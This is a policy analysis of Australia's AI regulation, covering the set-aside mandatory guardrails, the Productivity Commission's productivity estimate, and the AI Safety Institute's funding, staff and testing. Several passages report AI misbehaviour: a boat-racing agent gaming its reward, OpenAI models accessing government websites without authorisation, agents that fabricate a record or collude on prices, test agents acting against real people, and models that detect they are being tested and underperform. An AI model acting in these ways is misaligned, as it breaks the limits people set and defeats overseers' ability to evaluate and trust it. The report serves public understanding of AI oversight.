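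The commission thought Australia should generally follow international rules on AI, because it imports much of its AI and its developers want to sell abroad, but it saw no consensus to follow. It calculated that jurisdictions with about 35 per cent of the combined GDP of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had passed broad AI laws. Most of these jurisdictions were in the European Union. Jurisdictions with 16 per cent had passed narrow laws, and those with the remaining 49 per cent had passed none, though some had bills under consideration.

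### Would broad rules slow adoption?

The Productivity Commission drew mainly on evidence from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The commission cited studies which found that European firms cut their data storage by 26 per cent relative to American ones, that investment in technology ventures fell by 24 per cent, and that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The commission acknowledged that most of this research was short-term and that firms may have adapted since.

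Another weakness of the comparison is that the GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data in Europe, whereas the guardrails would have applied only to high-risk AI. The guardrails might have discouraged some businesses, but the GDPR studies don't reliably indicate how many.

Australian companies also complained about not knowing what the rules would be. AIIA told the commission that unfinished lawmaking had created a "wait-and-see" effect and was dampening investment. It supported using existing frameworks until the direction of AI was clearer. It had been more open to new rules in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), where it backed clear, risk-based regulation as long as the framework stayed flexible. Accounting software company MYOB asked when the guardrails would arrive, what counted as high-risk, and who in a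 supply chain would be legally responsible. Healthcare company Montu feared overly cautious rules but said the absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

These submissions suggest that the long period of indecision did harm. They are weaker evidence against the guardrails themselves, because a finished law would have answered most of MYOB's questions. The commission believed that new rules would add to the uncertainty, since they could overlap with old ones and courts might have to interpret them. Westpac, one of the largest banks, had similarly argued that financial firms already faced extensive regulation, much of which would apply to AI. The commission also noted that many large organisations already followed practices similar to the guardrails. Compulsory rules would probably have changed little for them and been a greater burden on small companies.

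The commission found that 82 per cent of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI in early 2025, compared with 33 per cent of firms with fewer than five. Australian businesses seemed to be behind their foreign peers. The commission could not say how much policy contributed to this, but suggested that Australia's generally low business investment was part of the explanation. Because the guardrails never took effect, only the prospect of them could have discouraged companies from adopting AI.

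### Where the $116 billion comes from

The Productivity Commission's best-known figure is its estimate that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy. The commission published the figure in its *Harnessing data and digital technology* release, which announced the interim report, and news coverage repeated it widely.

The Productivity Commission used a method from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist. Acemoglu multiplied the share of economic activity that AI will affect by the average gain in multifactor productivity in that activity, meaning the extra output from the same labour and capital. The commission changed two of his assumptions, which more than quadrupled the result.

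| Assumption or result | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in affected activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Productivity gain across the economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, at 2022 prices, in which each firm had to pay for its own system. The commission expected computing costs to keep falling and pointed out that most firms can buy a ready-made product, such as a chatbot subscription for about $40 a month. It assumed that AI would be profitable for 50 per cent of tasks with custom-built systems and 90 per cent with ready-made ones, and averaged the two.

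The other change was to count the capital that AI saves as well as the labour. Acemoglu and the commission both assumed that AI cuts the labour needed for an affected task by 21.5 per cent. Labour accounts for only about half of income, so Acemoglu's overall gain for those tasks is about half as large. The commission argued that AI often saves capital too. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, their employer also needs fewer laptops and less office space. The commission assumed that half of all uses would save both, which raised the gain to 16.4 per cent.

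Multiplying 14 per cent by 16.4 per cent gives 2.3 per cent. The commission then divided by labour's share of income, 0.53, a standard approximation that allows for the extra investment that higher productivity encourages. The result is a 4.3 per cent rise in labour productivity and, if population and working hours stay the same, in GDP. That is about $116 billion, or $4,400 per person. The commission described this as extra GDP "over the next decade". Since 4.3 per cent of a single year's GDP is already about $116 billion, the estimate is better understood as how much larger annual GDP would be by the end of the decade than as a ten-year total.

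The commission had good reasons to raise Acemoglu's figures, particularly on the cost of ready-made tools. But it chose the even splits between custom and ready-made systems, and between the two kinds of saving, as reasonable middle values rather than measuring them. A gain of 0.5 per cent, close to Acemoglu's estimate, would be worth about $26 billion. Other studies estimated gains as high as 13 per cent, and the commission noted that most of the evidence on individual tasks came from older, less capable models. Slow uptake could reduce the gain, and faster scientific progress could make it much larger.

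The figure also measures the effect of AI, not the cost of regulating it. The commission said in an appendix that it could not directly estimate the impact of AI reforms. Australia might have gained nearly all of the $116 billion with the guardrails in place. It might have gained more if Husic was right that people would use AI more when they trusted it.

Much of the public argument missed this distinction. *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, presented the interim report as offering these gains only if Australians gave up important protections. The commission had not calculated any such trade-off, but it encouraged this reading by warning in the same chapter that burdensome regulation could forfeit AI's benefits. In *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025),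 the campaign group Digital Rights Watch accused the commission of having "swallowed the AI marketing hype".

### How the government changed course

Husic lost the industry portfolio in May 2025. ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making, wrote that the guardrails process "evaporated" when Ayres replaced him. The change of minister probably mattered, but the process does not seem to have ended immediately. Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reported in August that the government was still preparing to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated Act and bans on the riskiest uses. The Productivity Commission's interim report that month recommended pausing the guardrails until agencies had finished their gap analyses.

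At the end of October, the industry department and the National AI Centre published the Guidance for AI Adoption, the first public sign of a change. It replaced the voluntary standard, then little more than a year old, and its ten guardrails with six practices. The practices ranged from stress-testing AI systems to having people oversee them, according to The Qldr's *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan*. Lee Hickin, the centre's executive director, said they would give business leaders clarity.

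The law firm White & Case, in *Australia launches new AI guidance*, called the early replacement "somewhat surprising" and thought it put the mandatory guardrails in doubt. That was a sensible inference, because the old standard had closely matched the proposed duties, so companies that followed it were partly prepared for legislation. In the new guidance, the department no longer asked companies to organise their work around the ten headings it had proposed to make law.

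The decision followed on 2 December in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The plan's three goals are to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread its benefits, and keep Australians safe. Under the third goal, the department wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Regulators would report gaps in the law to the institute, businesses would have voluntary guidance, and the government would introduce targeted laws where needed. MinterEllison told its clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI Act.

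The Productivity Commission sent its final report to the Treasurer eight days later, so only the interim report could have influenced the plan. By December the commission had no need to recommend a pause, and it instead named the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of laws that should be a last resort. In *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, the law firm Mallesons took this to mean that such measures should not proceed without proven gaps, and agreed. The commission had also relaxed its test slightly. In August it would have allowed AI-specific law only where neutral rules were not feasible, but in the final report it also allowed such law where neutral rules were feasible but inadequate.

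The permanent expert advisory body was the last part of the earlier programme to be dropped. ADM+S reported that the government had spent 15 months and $200,000 convening it before scrapping it in February 2026, "again with little explanation". When explaining the decision to a senator, the industry department said it had other sources of advice, including the institute. Public servants can do much of the technical work the body might have done, but outside members would have been better placed to say publicly that an existing law was failing.

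### Paused, abandoned or superseded?

The government barely explained what had happened to the guardrails. Neither the plan's safety chapter nor *National AI Plan*, the release in which Ayres and Charlton launched the plan, mentioned them. The release promised a "careful balance between innovation and protection". The department was more direct on the web page for the 2024 consultation. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the department said there that feedback on the proposal had helped form the plan. Kosterit quotes the decision as not to proceed "at this time", and adds that industry had warned the guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation.

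The commission used "paused" to describe a delay that would end when the gap analyses were complete. The government set no such condition and gave no date for returning to the proposal. "Superseded" is accurate for the voluntary standard, which the new guidance replaced, but misleading for the mandatory guardrails. The plan became government policy in their place but imposed none of their duties on developers or deployers.

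"Set aside" is more accurate than "abandoned", because the government stopped work on the proposal without ruling it out. "Abandoned" describes the practical result well, since there was no bill and no timetable, but it leaves out the words "at this time" and the department's statement in the plan that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. The government returned to the idea of binding rules in July 2026, when Albanese promised mandatory standards for AI, and in November he announced duties for frontier developers.

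### The critics and the government's replies

Business groups and universities mostly welcomed the plan. The Business Council of Australia called it an important step towards a "once-in-a-generation economic opportunity", Kosterit reports, and the Group of Eight research universities praised it as comprehensive.

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) also welcomed it, despite being among the groups that had disagreed with delaying mandatory rules. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, told IAPP that the institute would help ensure AI products complied with Australian law "before being placed on the market". The institute has no power to keep a product off the market, so this part of the ACTU's support relied on a pre-market check that the plan did not create.

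Critics objected to both the decision and the way the government made it. The proposal had followed two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, and ADM+S complained that the government had dropped it "with almost no explanation". ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* argued that the difficulties of applying existing laws to AI, which the government had identified years earlier, remained. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that legal and academic experts had warned that organisations using automated decisions in high-stakes settings would remain exposed.

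ADM+S had told the Productivity Commission that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are "extremely difficult" to apply, and that an overarching AI law is needed to make them work. This is the best reply to the claim that most AI harms are already unlawful, because people can't enforce a right if they can't find out that a company has breached it. The commission answered that the problem does not affect every law and that gap analyses would show where it does. Both may be right, but people harmed where existing laws don't work would have to wait for those analyses.

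The government replied that it would deal with harms as it found them. In the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed the criminal offence for deepfakes, possible restrictions on apps that create fake nude images, and an updated Privacy Act. It had also ruled out a copyright exception that would have let AI developers use Australian work without permission. The Australian Government argued in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) that AI affects every portfolio and therefore needs coordination across government. By July 2026 its priorities included legislating a digital duty of care, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026).

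These measures support the government's claim that it was still willing to legislate. But in 2024 the industry department called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks, and the government has not explained why that judgement was wrong or out of date. It could have cited the reviews by the TGA, the health department and the Treasury, which found mostly minor problems in their own fields, but the commission listed no completed review of employment or discrimination law.

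## Where the institute sits, what it costs and who works there

Relying on existing laws made the institute more important, because regulators who know little about AI need someone to tell them what it can do. In November 2025, industry department officials told Ayres that the institute was "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI". They gave the institute's work to one branch of the department, with an average budget of about $7.5 million a year.

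Two of the released ministerial submissions describe the institute in most detail. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources addressed the first to Ayres in November 2025 and attached a plan for setting the institute up. The second, addressed to Charlton in February 2026, covers the institute's objectives, teams and money. The department removed many passages before releasing them, including nearly all of the February section on progress, on grounds that included national security and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. Later public statements by ministers and officials are therefore the best evidence of whether the department kept to its plan.

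### The announcement and the set-up plan

At a press conference on 25 November 2025, Ayres (2025), in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute would be running "early in 2026" and would be "funded to do its job properly", but would not say how much money that meant. Charlton added that the government was keeping a commitment it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. He said he preferred an institute to new rules because any rules made that day would be out of date within six to twelve months. That is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into law, but a weaker one against duties such as testing a system or keeping records, which do not depend on how any particular model works.

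The idea had wide support. Information Age reported that the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had both called for an institute. Toby Walsh, who had served on the temporary AI Expert Group, responded with "Bravo!" The opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, said the announcement did not make up for "Labor's dithering" and complained of mixed messages because Husic was still publicly calling for an AI Act.

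The Department of Industry, Science and Resources already had the basics of a system for monitoring upstream risks (dangers that come from a model's capabilities or from how a company builds and trains it) and downstream harms (what people suffer when someone uses an AI system). It also had staff working with institutes abroad. It still had to hire people, buy computer systems and build a way to test models. It expected this to take several months and warned that the summer holidays would slow it down.

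| Milestone | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 25 November 2025 | On time |
| National AI Plan | 2 December 2025 | On time |
| Funding | Mid-year budget update | Confirmed in December 2025 |
| In-house testing of frontier AI | 30 April 2026 | Ministers gave no start date; testing with partners was under way by July |
| Working institute | April 2026 | Opened 2 June 2026 |

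Charlton declared the institute "operational as of today" in *Speech to AFR AI Summit*. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* gives the date as 2 June. The department had planned to open the institute "early in 2026", so it opened at least a month late.

More important, the department either missed its 30 April deadline for in-house testing or has not confirmed meeting it. In May, a department spokesperson would say only that the institute would be "operational soon". In July, Charlton said it was already testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month of operations. Neither statement shows that the department had its own testing capability by the deadline, and the second suggests that the institute was relying at least partly on other organisations.

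### A branch with four teams

The institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, whose head, Simon Writer, approved both submissions. Its general manager is at Senior Executive Service Band 1, the lowest of the public service's three senior executive grades. The general manager reports to the division head, who reports to Ayres through the department's secretary.

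The institute's employees are ordinary public servants. The department recruits them on merit and holds them to the usual public service rules on security and conflicts of interest. Those rules are particularly relevant because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

In the February submission, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources divided the branch into four teams:

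- **Emerging AI Risks** follows developments in AI and tries to identify both upstream risks and downstream harms early.
- **Technical AI Safety Evaluation** tests advanced systems and does related research, looking for new capabilities, risks and ways in which the systems fail.
- **AI Risk Advisory** advises agencies and regulators on good practice, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
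- **AI Regulatory Engagement** handles requests from the rest of government, follows changes in the law, and tracks what regulators do about the risks that the institute raises.

Suppose a new model can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. The Emerging AI Risks team would notice the first reports of fraud. The evaluation team would test how easily the model produces a convincing copy and whether its safeguards can stop a scammer. The advisory team would recommend protections, and the engagement team would pass the advice to the agencies that deal with scams and record whether they acted on it. The National AI Centre would then write guidance for businesses, but neither it nor any of the teams could order the developer to change the model.

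Only one of the institute's four teams has testing as its main job, although Charlton called the institute "a national testing capability". The other three mostly collect information and share it across government. This structure is sensible if existing regulators are to handle enforcement, because a test result is of little use until it reaches someone with the power to act. It also means the testers share a small budget with three other teams.

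### Leadership and staff

In February 2026 the department had only an acting general manager for AI governance, Chelle Adamson. Kate Conroy, a philosopher, took over in May. ABC News (2026) first reported her appointment, citing two people who were not authorised to speak, and the department then confirmed it. It was odd that the department had not announced who would run the institute, since Ayres had promised that it would operate with "transparency".

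Conroy has spent much of her career working on how governments and armed forces use AI. She was chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems, and later worked for the Queensland government on rules for managing AI risks. She co-wrote a framework for government use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. She has a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University in the United States, according to *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, a speaker biography from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

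She also remains the Royal Australian Air Force's lead on responsible AI, as a reservist. In that role she helped introduce the first AI system to run live on one of its aircraft, the P-8A Poseidon patrol plane. She described that system as "a helper, not a decider", and in a 2022 paper she warned about how handing more of their decisions to AI could affect military personnel. Her reserve work gives her experience with systems whose failure could kill people, but it also takes some of her time.

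Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland had wanted a different kind of leader. When the government announced the institute, he told Information Age that it needed someone focused on the safety of frontier AI "with credibility in Silicon Valley", who could negotiate with companies for access. In *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, the journalist Cam Wilson considered Conroy very qualified. He thought that choosing her over someone from industry or with deep technical expertise signalled what the government wanted.

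The department had left that choice open. *General Manager, AI Safety Institute*, the job advertisement, accepted degrees in fields from computer science and mathematics to law, economics and the behavioural sciences. The department advertised separately for a technical leader in *Head of AI Safety Research and Testing*. A general manager who spends much of her time persuading regulators may not need to be a leading machine-learning researcher, as long as someone who works closely with her is.

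By July the institute had some of that expertise. Charlton announced that Professor Paul Salmon would start leading its safety science research that month, and said its staff included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and at the UK's AI Security Institute. Conroy told the same forum that the institute would work on immediate harms, particularly those affecting marginalised people, as well as frontier risks (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*).

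Charlton gave no headcount in his speech. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, including superannuation and office costs, the institute's average annual budget would pay for about 37 people and leave nothing for computing. The real number is probably lower, unless the department pays some of the staff from its other funds.

### The budget, year by year

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources tabled a list of its new funding, *2025-26 MYEFO Measures*, at a Senate hearing in February 2026. The list includes $29.8 million for the institute over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The February submission gives the same figures, but Charlton used $29.9 million in public.

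The difference is almost certainly due to rounding. *Policy decisions taken since the 2025 PEFO*, part of the Australian Government's mid-year budget update, lists the money by financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June.

| Financial year | Funding ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 3.6 |
| 2026–27 | 10.5 |
| 2027–28 | 7.8 |
| 2028–29 | 8.0 |
| Four-year total, adding the rounded figures | 29.9 |

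The Treasury rounds each year's figure to the nearest $100,000, so the sum of four years' figures can differ from the true total by up to $200,000. A true total of $29.8 million is consistent with every figure in the table. Rounding cannot explain Weatherall's figure of $29.4 million, which is probably a mistake.

The May 2026 budget does not seem to have changed the amount. *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's June report for the news agency AAP, still put the four-year total at $29.9 million. The government's next regular opportunity to add money is the mid-year update due in December 2026.

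Funding averages $7.45 million a year over the four years, peaking in 2026–27 and then falling by about a quarter. The peak may cover one-off costs such as buying computers. On the published figures, the institute will have less money each year than it has now, although Ayres told senators that it would "get stronger and better over time".

The same budget update provided about $225 million over the same four years for using AI in the public service, more than seven times what it gave the institute. The comparison indicates how the government divided new spending between adopting AI and checking it. It doesn't prove that the institute has too little, because the public service money pays for a much larger undertaking.

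### How the funding compares abroad

The institute's critics usually compare it with the institutes in the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore. Weatherall gives figures for all three in Australian dollars, and Dudley-Nicholson gives them for the UK and Canada. The table shows them as yearly averages.

| Country | Reported funding (A$) | Average per year (A$) | Multiple of Australia's |
|---|---|---|---|
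| Australia | 29.8 million over four years | 7.45 million | 1 |
| Canada | About 50 million over five years | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Singapore | About 11 million a year | 11 million | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | About 120 million a year | 120 million | 16 |

The British figure is the least certain. Weatherall reports that the UK's 2025 spending review allocated about $460 million to its institute, but does not say over how many years. That would be $115 million a year over four years, close to Dudley-Nicholson's figure, or about $153 million a year over three. On any of these figures, the UK spends at least fifteen times as much as Australia. Exchange rates also change, so small differences between the other countries mean little.

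Population explains some of the gap. Australia has about 28 million people and Canada more than 41 million, so Australia spends slightly more per person, at about 27 cents a year compared with 24. The UK and Singapore spend far more, at about $1.70 and $1.80 per person.

However, testing a frontier model costs about the same for a country of six million people as for one of sixty million. Total funding is therefore a better guide to what the institute can test than funding per person.

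### Is it enough for serious testing?

Walsh, who had warmly welcomed the institute, told ABC News that its big challenge would be to provide "meaningful support and advice" with the funding it has. When the government announced the institute, Alexander Saeri, a researcher at the University of Queensland and MIT, warned that it would need money for computing as well as talent. Weatherall reported that a significantly larger budget had strong support at the AI Safety Forum in July.

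Weatherall also compared the institutes' budgets with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. This makes the task look more hopeless than it is, because OpenAI pays to invent and train its models, whereas a government tester works with a finished or nearly finished model, often on the developer's own computers. The UK institute is a fairer comparison because it does the same kind of work. It has become one of the world's leading safety organisations and was among the first to publish an evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release as too dangerous.

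*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, proposes up to $100 million a year, about thirteen times the present average and close to British levels. The article calls this "a rounding error" in a federal budget of $735 billion and argues that it could make Australia a world leader in a fast-growing industry. The amount is small relative to the budget, but so is the cost of many worthwhile programs. The industrial benefit is much harder to predict than the extra testing the money would buy.

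Independent senator David Pocock raised the comparison with the UK and Canada at Senate estimates, where senators question ministers and officials about spending. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) dates the hearing to 2 June, the day Charlton declared the institute open. According to Dudley-Nicholson, Ayres answered that the government had made a "substantial investment" and that the institute's capability would evolve. The department was still recruiting staff.

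The government's better answer is that the institute does not have to do everything itself. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share testing methods, expertise and information about risks. At home, the institute works with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. Charlton said that the experience of the UK institute's first years would "flow directly into ours". If British testers already have a good way to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, Australia gains little by paying to develop another.

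Partners have their own priorities, though. A British team has little reason to check whether a chatbot gives accurate advice about Australian welfare payments, or whether its safeguards work in Aboriginal languages. The institute's budget is probably enough for a small group to study a few such questions well and check its partners' findings. With one technical team among four and less than $8 million in most years, it could not independently test every major new model for every serious danger. The government could defend this limit as reasonable for a country of Australia's size, but Ayres told reporters in November 2025 that the institute would have "all the capabilities that it needs".

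### Is a branch of the industry department independent enough?

Senators questioned the department about the institute's "structure and governance" nine days after the announcement, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025). The institute's position creates a conflict because Ayres is responsible for finding AI's risks but is also the minister for industry, and the first goal of his National AI Plan is to capture AI's economic opportunities.

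Charlton's speech on 2 June illustrated the problem. He spent most of it on why Australia should build an AI industry and attract data centres, quoted Ayres as saying that the biggest risk "may be being left behind", and gave the institute's opening a few lines. Like Husic before him, Charlton argued that safety helps the industry by earning public trust. This is often true over the long term, but the two aims can conflict in the short term, for example if the institute finds a serious fault in a model whose developer is about to announce a large investment in Australia.

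In that situation, the general manager could report the fault to senior officials and the minister, but they would strongly influence whether the public heard about it. No Act protects the institute's budget or guarantees its right to publish. Ayres told senators he had no doubt that the department would give him "frank and fearless advice", the traditional Australian phrase for what public servants owe their ministers. He may well be right, which should reassure people who worry that the minister won't hear bad news. But such advice is normally confidential, so he could still keep the news to himself.

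Another concern is how the institute's findings reach industry and the public. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources made the National AI Centre the main channel because the centre already had the contacts. The centre exists to help businesses adopt AI, so people whose job is to encourage the technology will often decide how to word warnings about it. The institute also publishes some reports itself, and Ayres and Charlton promised in their announcement that it would publish research for industry, academics and the public. The concern will matter much less if the institute regularly publishes unwelcome results.

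Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that an adviser inside a department can see confidential material, speak to ministers before they decide, and work with agencies that would hesitate to share secrets with an outside body. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists the National Intelligence Community among the groups it works with. A university centre would find it harder to learn from an intelligence agency how criminals were using a new model, or to get an urgent warning to several regulators on the same day.

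Ayres also pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes are part of government departments. The British institute is good evidence that a government body can test powerful models and publish what it finds. But it has far more money than Australia's, and its reputation would make it embarrassing for a minister to silence. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but is on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

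Australia could give the institute both access and independence. The Productivity Commission advises the government from within the Treasurer's portfolio, but it has its own Act and publishes its reports, including ones that ministers dislike. Parliament could give the institute similar protection without moving it out of government. An easier step would be for Ayres to promise that the institute will publish its evaluations within a fixed time, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets.

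The November 2026 plan for a regulator makes the question of the institute's independence more pressing. Officials expect the institute to assess the safety of frontier models, and its findings could one day lead to penalties for a developer. The developer and the public would want to know that the minister responsible for attracting AI companies to Australia had no say in the result.

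## How the institute monitors and tests AI

The institute's staff need to find out what AI models can do and how they affect people in Australia before they can advise anyone. They monitor evidence from other organisations and test models, either alone or with partners. By early December 2026, the institute had published one study but no test results of its own for any named frontier model.

### Upstream risks and downstream harms

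In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources divides this work into upstream risks, which arise from a model's capabilities or from how a company builds and trains it, and downstream harms, which people experience when someone uses an AI system. Charlton gave an example of an upstream risk in his July speech. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the points it earned by hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It outscored every human player without finishing the race. The researchers wanted it to win but had rewarded it for points, and they could see the mistake before anyone outside the laboratory used the system.

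A teenager's emotional dependence on a companion chatbot is a downstream harm. Testers can check whether the chatbot encourages long conversations, but they can't learn from the model alone how many teenagers stop seeing their friends.

Developers usually learn of upstream risks first because they have the model before anyone else. A parent, a bank or a regulator is more likely to notice downstream harm, and the developer may never hear of it. The institute therefore needs good relations both with developers and with the people and organisations likely to notice downstream harm.

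### From first signal to written advice

The upstream case with the fullest public record concerns multi-agent systems, in which AI agents interact with each other. It began before the institute existed, with *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), a study the Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The study identifies six ways agents could fail when several of them work in the same environment.

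The department then paid for a follow-up on agents that belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sorted multi-agent systems into three tiers. In the first, one organisation controls every agent, as with coding agents working on its private software. In the second, several organisations put agents into a shared marketplace and agree on common rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. With each tier, an organisation can prevent fewer of the possible failures by itself.

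The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) described one failure of the first kind in its summary of the report. Several agents shared a file system in a public experiment. One invented a contact list that had never existed and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts, and the rest treated the file as evidence that someone had corrupted a real list. The whole group then tried to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover. An organisation could reduce this risk by making agents exchange information in a fixed format, or by running them on different models that are less likely to share blind spots.

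Problems between companies are harder to fix. If two shops use pricing agents, each agent may learn that it earns more by matching the other's price rises than by charging less. Customers would then pay more, even though neither shop told its agent to collude and neither can see the whole pattern. A shared marketplace could monitor all the agents and halt trading when their prices moved together.

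Reid and colleagues drew on existing research and consulted ten people about industry practice. They did not test any models, so the report is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does. The department's summary says that none of the failures are "entirely new", but a few paragraphs later it says that multi-agent systems pose "an entirely new set of risks". The first description is more accurate, since the report compares the failures to familiar ones such as price-fixing.

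The institute released the report on 10 August 2026, a little over a year after the first study, which was a long gap for a technology that companies were already using. On the same day, *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) presented the research to businesses on behalf of the National AI Centre. Reid and colleagues showed policymakers which risks no organisation could control, but made no policy recommendations.

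The institute has not published a comparable record for an ordinary downstream harm, such as the case of the dependent teenager. The best-documented case that affected an Australian service is the Medicare portal breach. OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The breach only partly fits the definition of a downstream harm because the cause was upstream, even though the effects reached a public agency.

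OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The institute learned of the breach nine days later. It then joined a rapid review with the Prime Minister's department, the Australian Signals Directorate and others. On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

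The institute's own monitoring did not detect the event. The institute first learned of it from the developer about three months later, and written advice followed in less than eight weeks.

### What the institute tracks, and how it might count harm

In the February submission, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the institute the job of monitoring what AI can do, its risks, its effects on people, and the technical and legal methods that others are trying out to reduce those risks.

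The institute's staff draw on regulators' reports of gaps in the law, and on experts, intelligence agencies, partner institutes and AI companies. The plan also committed the institute to seeking the views of unions, businesses and researchers. In April 2026, the department held information sessions for unions, industry groups and community advocates.

Australia's AI Safety Institute expects to gain "important insights into the actual effects" of AI on families, communities and businesses. It has not published a count of those effects or a method for counting them.

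Counting AI harms would be difficult. If a scammer clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to transfer money, her bank may record a fraud and the police a crime, without either noting that the scammer used AI. Adding the two sets of records together could also count her twice. The institute would have to define an AI harm, persuade regulators to use the same definition, and find out how many people used a product without trouble. It does not run a public advice service, so much of its information will probably be second-hand.

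This gap is more serious because the government prefers to rely on existing laws. The first step in the Productivity Commission's gap analyses is to determine whether AI makes a harm more likely. An agency can't judge that well from a few alarming cases, and the institute is the obvious body to collect better figures.

The rapid review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour (an AI system pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and of cyber incidents involving agents. This would give the institute a steadier supply of upstream cases. Developers could report less about downstream harms, because they often don't know what happens to people who use their products.

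### What the institute can test

Officials listed in-house testing of frontier AI among the more complex parts of setting up the institute. They planned to recruit technical experts first, to begin assessing the risks and capabilities of frontier models. The department has not confirmed that the testing was operational by its target date of 30 April 2026.

Testing of some kind had begun by July. Charlton told the AI Safety Forum that the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI", but he named no model, test or result. In reply, former minister Husic welcomed the work but complained that the government had "just let 12 months waltz right on past us", Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*.

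What the institute can learn about a model depends on its access to it. Its staff can subscribe to a commercial model as any customer can, or download one released for anyone to run. Either is enough to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. To find out whether a model could help someone plan a cyberattack, testers often want a version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. They need the developer's help to get such a version or to test a model before release.

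The institute's technical partners are the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO. The government has not said which tests they carry out. The directorate's cyber security website has guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access to copy the conditions a real attacker would have. The UK institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. Because a much larger institute lost control of a test, the Australian one has good reason to move slowly on the most dangerous kinds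 and to rely on the directorate's help.

CSIRO's work with the institute is closer to basic research. It leads a project on how people can oversee and check AI systems that do large amounts of work with little supervision, and the Australian and British institutes support it. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

The project is also relevant to a weakness of testing. Weatherall points out that in some experiments models have detected that they were being tested and underperformed. Even a tester with complete access could therefore get a misleading result.

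### The agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft

The government has published memorandums of understanding with two frontier developers, both American companies. Ayres signed both memorandums for the Commonwealth. The table draws on the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) and *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026).

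| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Date signed | 1 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
| Work with the institute | Technical exchanges on new capabilities and risks | Technical exchanges and joint research, including on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities |
| Other safety research | Possible work with Australian universities | Overreliance on chatbots and emotional dependency, especially among young people |
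| Data | Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude | None specified |
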